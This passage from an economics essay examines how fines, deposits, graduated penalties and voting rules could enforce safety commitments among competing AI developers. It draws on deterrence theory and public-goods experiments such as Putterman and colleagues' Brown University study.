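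Requiring a second auditor to confirm every accusation is worth the extra missed breaches, provided that the two auditors err independently. With one auditor that catches 80 percent of breaches and wrongly accuses 10 percent of compliant members, the fine must be 20 to deter breaches, and a compliant member nets 28. With a second, equally accurate auditor, those rates fall to 64 and 1 percent. The fine rises to about 22, but a compliant member nets 29.8 because false accusations are rarer.

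In the formula, raising the chance of a wrongful fine by 0.1 weakens deterrence as much as lowering the chance of catching a free-rider by 0.1. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, call this the standard prediction but show that wrongful fines weaken deterrence more than missed offenders do if people dislike risk, losses or wrongful punishment itself.

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran's *Judicial error and cooperation* (2016) tested both errors in a public goods game with formal sanctions. Punishing contributors and failing to punish free-riders reduced cooperation to a similar extent, but when players could choose which error to prevent, they preferred to prevent the punishment of contributors. The table suggests why companies might have the same preference. A company that means to keep its promises pays every wrongful fine itself, whereas a missed breach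 harms it only indirectly.

All these figures apply when the fines leave the group, for example by going to a fund for accident victims. If the bank instead shares them equally among all five developers, an offender gets a fifth of its own fine back, so the fine has to be a quarter larger. It rises from 35 to 43.75 when *e* is 0.1, and from 56 to 70 when *e* is 0.25. Compliant members then receive as much on average as they pay, and they net 30. If the bank splits each fine among only the other four members, compliant members also net 30 and the fine need not rise.

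In theory, then, sharing the fines makes even the compact with a 25 percent rate of wrongful fines workable. But a company that wrongly loses 56 units this year recovers them only slowly, as the auditor wrongly fines other members. Sharing also gives every member a financial interest in its rivals' convictions, which is dangerous if members supply the evidence against each other.

Only the product of probability and fine matters to someone indifferent to risk, so the parties could save money on audits by catching one free-rider in a hundred and fining it 1,400. Becker concludes that this would be the cheapest policy if offenders were indifferent or averse to risk. But he also notes a widespread view that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. In his model this means that they like risk, and the best policy then combines a moderate probability with a moderate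 punishment. Rare audits with enormous fines would also make a single mistake by the auditor ruinous.

### When the prize is larger than the company

The policy of rare but enormous fines has a further limit, because no one can collect more than the offender's entire wealth. Polinsky and Shavell's *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (1984) credits Becker, in a footnote, with showing that this is also the best fine for a person indifferent to risk. Even in the game, a fine of 56 is more than the 44 units that a successful free-rider has at the end of a round.

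The steady gain of 14 per round may understate the problem. Suppose five equally placed developers are racing to build a system that will be worth $1 trillion to whoever finishes first and nothing to the others. Apart from that prospect, each company is worth $400 billion. If all five keep their safety commitments, each has a 20 percent chance of winning. A developer that secretly skips its tests while the others complete theirs raises its chance to 50 percent.

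The breach is then worth 30 percent of $1 trillion, or $300 billion. If the auditor catches half of all breaches and never accuses anyone wrongly, the fine has to be $600 billion. But the company has only $400 billion, so the expected penalty can't exceed $200 billion, whatever figure the parties write into the rule.

They could postpone the fine until the race is over, when a winner could pay it out of the prize. But the others would then have the least power to make the winner pay, and a developer that cheated and lost would still have only its $400 billion. Alternatively, they could detect more breaches. If they detected 75 percent of them, the threat of losing the whole company would just offset the gain from cheating.

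A third option is to make the breach less valuable. Aarne and Petrie argue that the stability of an AI agreement depends on how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. If cheating raised a developer's chance of winning from 20 to only 25 percent, the gain would be $50 billion and a fine of $100 billion would be enough. One way to reduce the gain is to detect breaches early enough for other developers to catch up before the lead matters. Aarne and Petrie add that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe, because a defector then gives up more safety.

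Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example in which the penalty is a return to racing rather than a fine. Two countries pause frontier AI development, and if one discovers that the other is secretly continuing, it restarts its own programme. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that secretly advances without being discovered in time gets 3.2. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7, and timely discovery lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat of a restart deters cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The threat is also credible, because a country that discovered the breach and kept pausing would get only 0.6, compared with 1.0 if it restarted.

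With a required detection rate of 32 percent, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. This doesn't matter as long as both governments make the calculation that the model assumes. If one of them is reckless or puts a higher value on winning, the other has little protection. Reducing the chance that cheating succeeds to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which in the example would cost far more than either country gains from the pause.

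A rule that deters cheating today may not deter it later. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up with the frozen leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and less than 6 after two years, which leaves the other country less time to discover the breach and respond. The monitoring needed for deterrence doubles over those two years, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries are willing to pay. These dates follow from payoffs that Gan invented, but the mechanism is more general, because a penalty that works by letting rivals catch up has to take effect before the cheater has benefited from the breach.

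### Fines, deposits and other forms

A fine is the simplest penalty to adjust, and Becker points out that it wastes very little. Someone else receives what the offender loses, minus the cost of collection, whereas most other punishments also hurt people who did nothing wrong. But a fine can be hard to collect in a voluntary compact. An offender can dispute the auditor's finding, leave the compact or not pay, and the other members may then need years in court to collect, unless a statute lets a government impose the fine.

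Under a deposit system, each member pays in advance and gets the money back if it complies. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, considers deposits for countries that no higher authority can punish. A penalty for such countries must be large enough to deter them, and they must expect someone to impose it. A deposit makes a penalty more credible because keeping money is easier than collecting it.

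*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits in the laboratory. Players first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the agreement took effect, the members chose their contributions, and those who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone who had paid a deposit got it back immediately, and all the players played an ordinary public goods game.

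The groups achieved nearly all the available gains when the agreement required every player to join, but deposits were far less effective, and in some cases disrupted cooperation, when it required only some of them to join. This is a concern for the Accord, which six companies signed and many other developers did not. Deposits might help the six keep their commitments to one another, but the experiment gives much less reason to expect a good overall result.

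The required deposit is calculated the same way as a fine. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a 10 percent chance of a wrongful finding, it has to be 35 units, more than the 20 that each developer starts with. In the imaginary race for $1 trillion, no company could deposit enough. A deposit requirement exposes this inability to pay before the compact starts, when the parties can still improve detection or narrow the promise, but it doesn't solve the problem. A deposit also ties up money. If a developer could earn 10 percent a year on its capital, a deposit of $10 billion would cost it $1 billion a year even if it never broke a promise.

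Smaller deposits may still be useful. In a later experiment, reported in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), Cherry and McEvoy found that agreements with deposits could increase contributions even when players were uncertain how much the public good would benefit them. They suggest that a deposit too small to deter anyone can still help members coordinate. This is hard to explain if players are purely self-interested, because a penalty below the threshold would then have no effect. Perhaps paying a deposit convinces the other members that a player intends to cooperate, and they cooperate in return. An affordable deposit might therefore be worth having for AI developers, but relying on one would be rash when the gain from cheating is very large.

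The members of the Frontier Model Forum could exclude a firm from shared information the same day, without needing a court or money. But the penalty is only as large as the value of what the firm would have learned, which is probably smallest for the firm that is furthest ahead. Exclusion can also harm the public, because a developer that no longer hears about a new way around its safeguards will leave its model open to attack. The members could reduce this risk by withholding commercially useful research while still passing on urgent warnings.

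Losing access to computing power would hurt almost any developer, even one that expects to win a prize larger than any fine, because it needs the computing power to win. Nvidia sells the chips and Google rents out computing capacity, and both signed the Accord. But an offender would keep the chips it already owned, so a halt in sales would take effect slowly. A cloud provider could cut off an offender at once, but every hospital or bank that used the offender's models would lose access too. The provider would also lose a customer or, if it developed models itself, weaken a competitor, so other signatories might doubt its motives. A narrower penalty would stop new training runs and leave existing services alone. Security processors like those that Aarne and Petrie describe might one day enforce such a limit, but for now someone would have to inspect the data centres.

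Unlike the other penalties, enforced delay doesn't require anyone to put a price on the breach. Suppose a developer releases its model three months early by skipping tests. If the auditor catches half of all such breaches, delaying the developer's next model by six months cancels the expected gain in time. If the auditor also wrongly accuses one compliant member in ten, the delay has to be 7.5 months. These figures are the same whether a month's lead is worth $1 billion or $50 billion, as long as a month is worth the same now and later. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) also uses slower development as the penalty in its model of an AI race. Delaying the next model is useless if the model released early decides the race, and the delay may help developers outside the compact.

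The Accord's existing penalty is publicity. *TEE-BFT* (2025), a paper on how to price the security of data centres, estimates that a listed company's share value falls by 7 to 8 percent on average after a security breach, and uses 7.5 percent as a reference. For a company worth $400 billion, that is $30 billion. That loss could easily outweigh the savings from skipping an audit, but it is a tenth of the gain from cheating in the imaginary race. The figure may also be too high for a broken safety promise. Investors worry about lost customers and repair costs after a security breach, but some may welcome the news that a company released a profitable model without finishing its tests.

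### Starting mild

If the auditor can make mistakes, a company may be reluctant to accept any rule under which a first finding costs it billions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a gentler approach in *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water, in some cases for centuries. In the communities whose arrangements lasted, penalties were usually graduated, starting small and rising with the seriousness of the offence and the number of repetitions. In some Japanese villages, a person who took plants from the common land out of season might owe the guard some saké, while someone who kept offending could face banishment.

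Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe most others do too. When someone receives a small penalty, they learn that their violation was noticed, and everyone else learns that the guards are watching. A small penalty also leaves room for honest mistakes. A family that takes firewood in a desperate winter can pay a small fine and remain a loyal member, while a ruinous fine might turn it against the arrangement.

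For AI developers, the strongest argument for starting with mild penalties is that auditors make mistakes. Suppose a heavy penalty is imposed only after two successive audits find a breach, and each audit detects half of all breaches but wrongly reports one for 10% of compliant members. If the errors are independent, a member that complied both times has a 1% chance of being penalized, compared with 25% for a member that breached both times. If a single audit were enough, the chances would be 10% and 50%, so the penalty would distinguish much less well between members that complied and those that didn't.

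Because of this caution, a company that breaches only once faces the heavy penalty just one time in twenty. This hardly mattered in Ostrom's villages, where one load of firewood did little harm and couldn't make anyone rich. But a developer racing for a decisive lead may need only one breach, and if the first penalty is mild, it could plan the breach and budget for the fine. A first penalty below the threshold makes sense only if the first offence can't do much damage or earn much money.

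The parties can get most of the benefit by matching penalties to the seriousness of the breach and being lenient only with minor first offences. Repeated late reports might bring a warning, then a small fine, then the loss of part of the deposit. Releasing a model above an agreed risk threshold would bring the full penalty the first time, once a second auditor had confirmed the finding. If every breach led to expulsion, a company that had already missed a deadline would have nothing more to lose by hiding a dangerous test result. Economists call this reasoning marginal deterrence, a topic covered in Polinsky and Shavell's survey *Public Enforcement of Law* (2008).

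Self-reporting, which the same survey covers, is another reason to reduce a penalty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could receive a smaller penalty, or none, if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, except in certain serious cases and cases of bad faith. Such leniency need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a company gains 14 from a breach, the auditor catches half of all breaches, and the fine is 30. A company that hides its breach can expect to pay 15. If a company that confesses pays 14.5, confessing is cheaper than hiding, and complying is still better than either because both amounts exceed the gain.

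## Whether parties with the same interests agree on a penalty

A well-calculated fine deters nobody unless the members adopt it, and the six signatories of the Accord have adopted none. That would be odd in the game with five developers, because all five do better with a deterrent penalty. Putterman and colleagues suspect that nobody had tested whether groups design such penalties for themselves because theory makes the answer look trivial.

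### The argument for agreement

The argument that they should agree has four premises:

1. All members have the same payoffs.
2. They understand how the rule would change everyone's behaviour.
3. Each votes for whatever earns it the most.
4. Each votes as if its own vote could decide the result.

Each developer would most like to free-ride on the other four, but without a penalty the others will reason the same way and hold back too. Each can expect 20 units without a penalty and 30 under a deterrent one, so all five vote for the penalty.

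The argument fails without the premise about deciding votes. Suppose four of the five parties vote for a fine of zero. The fifth can't change the result, so it loses nothing by voting for zero as well. Five votes for zero are therefore an equilibrium, meaning no party can do better by changing only its own vote, even though all five would prefer a fine. Game theorists exclude this outcome by assuming that voters occasionally make mistakes. The other four might then split evenly, so a vote for the better rule may help and can't hurt.

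However, a member whose vote is unlikely to decide the outcome loses little on average by voting against its own interest. If each of the other four favours the penalty with a probability of 90 percent, they split two against two about 5 percent of the time. A member that opposes the penalty then gives up 5 percent of 10 units, or half a unit per round on average. Someone who dislikes fines on principle might accept that loss to express their view.

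### Groups that designed their own penalty

Putterman and his colleagues tested the argument in the summer of 2009 with 80 undergraduates at Brown University. The students played in 16 groups of five, which stayed together for 24 periods. Eight groups played the public goods game without penalties throughout. The other eight played four periods without penalties, then voted on a penalty rule five times, once every four periods.

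Each vote had three steps. The members first decided by majority whether to penalize the units a player kept or the units a player contributed. Each member then proposed a maximum fine, and the group adopted the median of the five proposals. They chose the exemption level the same way. A group that wanted no penalty could set the fine to zero. The members voted privately, could not communicate, and learned only the result. The instructions did not suggest what might be worth penalizing or why anyone would want a fine.

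The Brown students had to assemble their penalty from parts that could also make free-riding worse, which was harder than approving a ready-made rule. In an earlier experiment by Tyran and Lars Feld, most groups voted for a severe penalty that the experimenters offered them.

The table shows the rule that each group adopted, with the maximum fine first and the exemption level second.

| Group | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Vote 4 | Vote 5 |
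|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 10 | 12 / 0 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 11 | 5 / 20 | 3 / 15 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 12 | 10 / 18 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 13 | 2 / 10 | 5 / 10 | 3 / 15 | 6 / 5, on contributions | 10 / 5, on contributions |
| 14 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 15 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 15 | 5 / 3 | 8 / 3 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
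| 16 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

In 38 of the 40 group votes, the majority chose to penalize keeping money back. Individual support was 80 percent in the first vote and at least 90 percent in every later one. The groups took longer to agree on an effective fine and exemption level. In the first vote, only Groups 9 and 16 adopted a rule that Putterman and his colleagues count as efficient. Group 9's fine of 14 was exactly at the threshold of 0.7 per unit, where a self-interested player is indifferent between contributing and keeping the money. Groups 10 and 14 set a substantial fine but an exemption level of zero, so nobody could owe it. Group 15's fine was steep, but it applied only to players who contributed fewer than 3 units.

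By the third vote, seven of the eight groups had the best possible rule, and they kept it to the end. In the 12 periods that followed, their members contributed the full 20 units in 419 of 420 decisions and 19 units in the other.

Contributions in the groups without penalties followed the usual pattern for this game, beginning at about 40 percent of the starting sum and then declining. From the fifth period on, the median contribution was 0 in these groups and 20 in the groups that voted. Students in the voting groups took home $32.85 on average, compared with $28.52 for the others. Both figures include a fee for attending and money from a reasoning test.

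These figures come from the 2010 working paper. In the abstract of the 2011 journal version, Putterman and colleagues again report that most groups quickly learned to choose efficient rules. They had seen the same pattern in pilot sessions with 70 people in Copenhagen.

The result is impressive but comes from only eight voting groups. Seven of them succeeded, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 47 percent to almost 100 percent. The experimenters also did not impose the same fines on any other groups, so the experiment shows that students could choose a penalty that worked, but not that it worked better because they had chosen it.

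Enforcement in the experiment also cost nothing and was always accurate. If audits cost each member more than 10 units a round, they would cost more than a deterrent penalty can gain in this game, and identical members would be right to vote the penalty down. Frequent wrongful fines can have the same effect. Putterman and his colleagues suggest that later experiments study costly sanctions and costly voting, and note that their students received a working democracy as "a free gift of the experimenters".

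### The group that failed

Group 13 began with a maximum fine of 2 units and an exemption level of 10. Because the group adopted the median, at least three of the five members must have proposed a fine of 2 or less. The rule fined players 0.2 for each unit they fell short of 10, too little to outweigh the gain of 0.7. The next two rules were also too weak, and in all three phases the group earned less than it had before there were any fines.

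In the fourth vote, the majority chose to penalize high contributions instead of low ones. Players could contribute up to 5 units without penalty, but each unit above that added to the penalty, which reached 6 for contributing everything. The fifth vote raised the maximum penalty to 10. Contributions, which had already been falling, fell further.

The reversal would have made some sense for self-interested players. Such a player contributes nothing under either rule, but ends with 17 under the third rule, after paying the fine of 3, and with 20 under the fourth, where no fine is due. A group that has known only weak penalties may reasonably conclude that penalties are a waste of money, although it could have abolished the fine directly. Putterman and his colleagues suggest that people who dislike fines may also vote this way to keep others from introducing a penalty that works.

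The failed group had the second-lowest average score on the reasoning test, but it was not unusually conservative and did not contain unusually many free-riders. One group is too little evidence to support an explanation.

Group 13 illustrates a risk of starting a compact with token fines. If the fines are too low to change anyone's behaviour, members might conclude that penalties don't work, rather than that the fines should be higher. But a group can recover from a weak start. Group 11's second rule was even weaker than its first, yet the group adopted the highest fine available at the next vote.

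The Brown students could experiment at little risk because a bad rule lasted only four periods and cost them a few cents. AI developers would get fewer attempts. If a penalty rule failed in its first year, some members might leave before the second vote.

### Voters who expect nothing to change

Premise 2 is demanding because voters have to foresee how others will act under a rule that nobody has tried. Suppose that no developer is contributing, so each has 20 units, and someone proposes a fine of 15 for contributing nothing. A developer that expects the other four to keep contributing nothing calculates that it will end with 5 if it pays the fine and 6 if it alone contributes. Both are much less than 20, so it votes no. It has overlooked that the fine will lead the others to contribute too, which would raise its payoff to 30.

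Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, argue that this error could be systematic, so that voters share the blame for bad policies that people usually attribute to politicians or institutions. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) had participants choose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would have made them better off. Only 27.5 percent supported the reform when it resembled a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they cause others.

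Ghidoni and his colleagues then changed the reform so that it would appeal even to voters who misjudged how others would respond. Adding what they call priority incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7 percent, and a reform with only these incentives received 70 percent support. Most of the increase came from participants with biased beliefs.

A compact could use the same idea by paying all fines to the members that complied. The pessimistic member would then expect to have 66 units if it alone contributed, made up of its own 6 plus four fines of 15, so it would vote yes. Once the rule was in force, everyone would contribute, nobody would pay a fine, and each member would end with 30 units. The drawback is that if the auditor wrongly convicted a member, other members would profit from the mistake.

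Students at Brown supported penalties much more readily than the participants who voted on the tax, perhaps because the students had first seen contributions fall for four periods. Companies can hire economists to explain how a penalty would change their rivals' behaviour. But an executive who doubts that the others will ever comply is reasoning like the pessimistic member, and past experience with voluntary promises may make that doubt reasonable.

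Premise 3, that everyone votes for their own payoff, was also only partly true at Brown, where students' attitudes somewhat affected how heavy a penalty they wanted. The premise is more plausible for companies, because boards and shareholders push them towards profit. However, a company may care more about its lead over competitors than about its own payoff. If all five developers' payoffs rise from 20 to 30, nobody's lead changes, so a developer that cares only about its lead has no reason to vote for the penalty.

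### A member that loses from the agreement

Equal payoffs are the least realistic premise for AI developers. Suppose that four of the five developers still receive 0.3 from each unit in the pot, but the fifth receives only 0.15, perhaps because it sells to customers who don't care about safety. If everyone contributes 20 units, the pot holds 100 and the fifth developer ends with 15. If nobody contributes, it ends with 20. It therefore votes against the penalty to protect its own payoff, even though it understands the rule perfectly.

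The compact would still raise the group's total from 100 to 135, so the four could pay the fifth to agree. If each of them gave it 2 units, it would end with 23 and each of the four would end with 28. They could instead ask it to contribute less.

| Contribution required of the fifth developer | The fifth ends with | Each of the others ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 14 | 20.1 | 28.2 |
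| 7 | about 26 | about 26 |
| 0 | 32 | 24 |

A self-interested member gains from a compact only if its marginal return is larger than its share of all contributions. When all five developers contribute 20 units, the fifth developer provides 0.20 of the total but receives only 0.15 of each unit, so it loses. When it contributes 14 of 94 units, its share is just below 0.15, and it gains slightly. *Endogenous Institution Formation for Public Good Provision*, a theoretical article in *The Manchester School*, derives a similar condition for members with unequal wealth and unequal valuations of the public good.

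The fifth developer is also harder to deter. It gains 0.85 from each unit it holds back, so the maximum fine must exceed 17 to deter it, compared with 14 for the other four. If the members set the maximum at 15, the four contribute, while the fifth keeps its money and pays the fine. So members with different interests may disagree about whether to have a penalty and may also need different penalties.

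### Unequal members in the laboratory

Inequality can keep a group from agreeing on a penalty even when every member would gain from one. Noussair and Tan (2009), in *Voting on Punishment Systems within a Heterogeneous Group*, put 48 students at Tilburg University into groups of four for 30 periods. Each player received 10 tokens per period. Each token contributed by two of the members gave everyone in the group 0.9, while each token from the other two gave everyone only 0.3. Members therefore differed in how much their contributions helped the group, but all received the same amount from the pot.

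The payoff formula shows what each kind of member stood to gain in one period if nobody punished anyone.

| Who contributes all 10 tokens | Each more productive member ends with | Each less productive member ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Only the two more productive members | 18 | 28 |
| Only the two less productive members | 16 | 6 |
| Everyone | 24 | 24 |

All four would rather have everyone contribute than nobody. But the less productive members would be happiest if only the others had to contribute.

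From the seventh period on, the groups voted on whom members could punish. They voted separately on four types of player, defined by whether the player was more or less productive and had contributed more or less than the average. If a type received more yes votes than no votes, members could spend their own tokens to reduce the income of any player of that type. These were peer sanctions, so members could still choose not to punish.

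Noussair and Tan based their experiment on an earlier one with identical members, in which most groups eventually allowed punishment only of low contributors. This rule led to the highest contributions in groups with unequal members too, about 7 or 8 tokens out of 10. When a group allowed no punishment, members contributed less than half a token on average. But only three of the six groups that voted every eight periods chose this rule in their last vote, and none of the six that voted every two periods did.

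The way members voted may explain this. They were more willing to permit punishment of the other type than of their own, perhaps to avoid being punished themselves later. Each group had two members of each type, so voting this way produced a tie, and a tie meant that nobody could punish that type. In the groups that voted every two periods, a complete ban on punishment was the most common result, in 25 of 72 votes. In the journal version, Noussair and Tan (2011) still conclude that voting tends to lead such groups to inferior rules.

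An AI compact could avoid part of this problem by voting on a single penalty for everyone who commits a given breach. If the members voted separately on penalties for large developers, small developers and chipmakers, each type of member would have a chance to exempt itself. Longer terms might also help, because members have more reason to get a rule right when it will last for years. But the difference between none of six groups and three of six is weak evidence for that, and total earnings did not differ significantly between the two schedules.

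A uniform duty may itself be unacceptable when some members benefit less. Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014), in *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, let groups of three vote on a rule setting their contributions to a shared pot, which would take effect only if all three approved it. Each player had 20 units. Two received 0.75 for every unit in the pot and the third received 0.5. Players could not contribute more or less than an approved rule required.

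One version of the rule required everyone to contribute all 20 units. The two players who benefited more would end with 45 each and the third with 30, compared with 20 each if nobody contributed. About 40 percent of the players in the third position voted no, even though they stood to gain 10 units. They gave up money to avoid an unequal result, whereas the developer with a return of 0.15 opposes the penalty to avoid losing money.

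Another version, which required only 8 units from the third player and left all three with 36, won more than 90 percent of votes. Kube and colleagues also offered the unequal duties to groups whose members all had the same return. About 45 percent of votes went against these duties, since one player would have contributed less for no good reason. People apparently objected to unequal payoffs rather than unequal duties.

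However, the equal-payoff rule gave the group a total of 108 units, compared with 120 if everyone contributed fully. Groups adopted the equal-payoff rule more often but gained less from it, so neither rule did as well as the uniform duty did among equal members.

Students who see one another's exact payoffs may care more about equality than companies do. Executives answer to shareholders, who would object if they refused $10 billion just because a rival would receive $25 billion. But companies do care about a rival's gain when the rival can use it against them, which would give them a commercial reason to vote as the students did.

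### Majority, median and unanimity

The voting rule determines whether disagreement blocks a penalty. The four developers with a return of 0.3 can outvote the fifth under majority rule, but the fifth can veto the penalty if the vote must be unanimous.

The median works well for choosing an amount, such as the size of a fine. Suppose the four each propose a fine of 18 and the fifth proposes zero. The median is 18, and no proposal from the fifth could lower it. Using the average instead would give one opponent much more power. Even if the four proposed 20, the highest amount the Brown students could choose, the average would be 16, which is too little to deter the fifth.

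At Brown, about 63 percent of individual votes matched the winning value, so the median hid much disagreement. The median also offers no protection when most members are mistaken, as in Group 13. Voting on one number at a time can lead to rules that make no sense as a whole, such as Group 14's fine of 20 with an exemption level of zero. Members could reduce that risk by voting on complete rules, each with a worked example of who would pay what. The six signatories of the Accord would also need a way to break ties, which the experimenters at Brown avoided by using groups of five.

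Requiring unanimity makes agreement much harder to reach. If each of six members has a 90 percent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, all six vote yes only 53 percent of the time, while at least four do so 98 percent of the time. Members with similar interests are unlikely to vote independently, but under unanimity a single member with different interests can block the rule.

Kube and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for unanimity. A member that votes yes can't end up bound while others remain free, because either everyone accepts the duty or nobody does. They trace this argument to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Unanimity is also the easiest rule to begin with, since it doesn't require anyone to give up control. Before the Second World War, international organizations such as the League of Nations usually decided matters of substance unanimously. Other voting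 rules became common only after the war, as permanent organizations multiplied. AI developers have little history of joint decisions, so they are closer to the earlier situation.

Majority rule has another weakness in a voluntary compact, because a company that expects to lose the vote can refuse to join. Members could combine the methods by unanimously adopting the duties and a permitted range of fines, then setting the exact fine by median. In the game with equal members, they might fix the exemption level at 20 and allow any fine from 15 to 20. Every fine in that range deters free-riding, so even a confused group like Group 13 could not have chosen one that was too weak.

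### Leading and trailing developers

All AI developers have some reason to want a penalty for reckless behaviour. An accident at one company can frighten every other company's customers and bring regulation on the whole industry. A catastrophe could make the race worthless for every company, including the leader. But some developers would lose more than others from particular commitments, especially a pause.

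In another imaginary race for a prize of $1 trillion, one developer has a 40 percent chance of winning and four others have 15 percent each. Without a compact, there is a 30 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. The developers can reduce the risk to 10 percent in two ways. They can all carry out the same tests, which leaves their chances of winning unchanged, or they can agree on a limit that holds the leader back until the others have caught up, which gives each a 20 percent chance. The table shows what the race is then worth to each developer, in billions of dollars.

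| | The leader | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| No compact | 280 | 105 |
| Equal testing | 360 | 135 |
| A limit that evens the odds | 180 | 180 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how parties that all want safety can still disagree about the terms. All five prefer equal testing to no compact, so they could unanimously adopt a penalty for skipping tests. In a majority vote between the two commitments, the limit would win by four to one. But the limit would leave the leader $100 billion worse off than having no compact, and the leader would refuse to sign whatever the fine. The leader would accept a commitment that cuts the risk to 10 percent only if it kept at least a 31 percent chance of winning.

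Which developers a pause favors therefore depends on its details. If everyone stops and resumes training on the same days, the leader may keep most of its advantage. If the rule only forbids models above a certain level of capability, it restrains the leader immediately but doesn't restrain its rivals until they reach that level. Such a limit could both improve safety, as trailing developers might argue, and help the leader's competitors, as the leader might object.

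Testing also burdens some members more than others. A $50 million audit is a minor expense for Google but could be a serious one for a small developer, and the same is true of a flat fine. The members could scale audit fees and fines to revenue. Nvidia's interests differ in another way, because it sells chips to companies it would be helping to restrain. A long pause in training could reduce its sales whichever developer was ahead.

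The conflict is milder if companies don't know who will be leading when the rule takes effect. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people agree more easily on general rules when they are uncertain how those rules will affect them personally. In the imaginary race, a developer that thinks it is equally likely to hold any of the five positions values equal testing and the limit that evens the odds at an average of $180 billion each. It values having no compact at only $140 billion, so it would support a penalty for breaking either commitment. Developers could create some uncertainty by writing rules that take effect two or three model generations from now. But a company confident of still being ahead by then would vote as if it already knew its position.

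## Cooperative attitudes and political views

The players at Brown all had the same payoffs, yet more than a third of their individual votes differed from the value their group adopted. Confusion explained some of these differences, but Putterman and colleagues suspected that attitudes also mattered, since a generous person might want to penalize free-riders and someone who dislikes coercion might oppose any fine. They measured each student's willingness to cooperate, political views and reasoning ability, and compared these with the votes.

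### Measuring willingness to cooperate

A contribution alone doesn't reveal a player's attitude. A student who puts in 15 units may be generous, or may hope to persuade the others to contribute in later rounds. Experimenters therefore ask each player for a complete schedule of contributions. The Brown students each stated what they would contribute if the other four contributed an average of 0 units, 1 unit, and so on up to 20.

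The 21 answers could cost the students money. In one extra round, the computer picked one member of each group at random and used that member's schedule to set their contribution, given what the other four had contributed in the first round. Players lost 0.7 for each unit they contributed, so a purely self-interested student would have answered zero to all 21.

| Type | Share of the 80 students | Schedule | Average answer |
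|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50% | Contributes more when the others contribute more | 8.2 |
| Free-rider | 31% | Contributes almost nothing, whatever the others do | 0.01 |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | Contributes more as the others do, up to a point, and then less | 4.1 |
| Other | 6% | No clear pattern | 6.5 |

A student who always matched the others exactly would have an average answer of 10, so the typical conditional cooperator gave somewhat less than the others.

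Conditional cooperators can't sustain cooperation in a group that also contains free-riders. Suppose that three of the five developers contribute whatever the other four contributed on average in the previous round, while the remaining two contribute nothing. If the three start with 20 units, each sees an average of 10 and contributes 10 in the next round, then 5, then 2.5. Their only way to respond to the free-riders is to contribute less. A penalty that made the two free-riders contribute fully would keep the average at 20, so the three would keep contributing 20. Conditional cooperators therefore have a reason to want a penalty, even if they would never need one to make them contribute.

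### Who voted for heavy fines

The more cooperative students proposed higher maximum fines, especially in the first vote. They were also more likely to penalize keeping money rather than contributing it, but this link was statistically significant only when Putterman and colleagues took political views into account. Cooperative attitude did not predict the exemption level.

The political questions came from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. One asked students to place themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). Students further to the right proposed lower fines, and from the second vote on they also proposed lower exemption levels. But students who thought that people need income differences as an incentive proposed higher fines and exemption levels in those later votes. They were also more likely to penalize keeping money, as were students who believed that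 hard work usually pays off. Both beliefs are often associated with conservatism, so conservative views were not all linked to the same kinds of proposals.

According to the working paper's text, students further to the right were less likely to vote for penalizing kept money, but the table of results gives that effect the opposite sign. The text and table agree on the results for the size of the fine. In the Copenhagen pilot sessions, more conservative participants were less likely to support either the penalty on kept money or a high rate.

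Women proposed lower fines than men with similar attitudes, even though the women's schedules were more cooperative. Putterman and his colleagues suggest that women may have disliked penalties more, but the experiment did not measure this. Students who scored higher on the reasoning test proposed higher fines than other students, but only in the first vote, possibly because the others later learned from experience.

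All these results are fragile. Only 40 students voted, and five votes by the same person are not independent. Putterman and his colleagues kept the political questions that best explained the votes, and replaced one of them when they analysed the size of the fine, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. The students answered the political questions after the game, so their experience in it may have influenced their answers. They also leaned left, with an average of 3.7 on the ten-point scale. The 2010 working paper describes the influence of attitudes on voting as significant, but the abstract of the 2011 journal version calls it "small but sometimes significant", which fits the evidence better.

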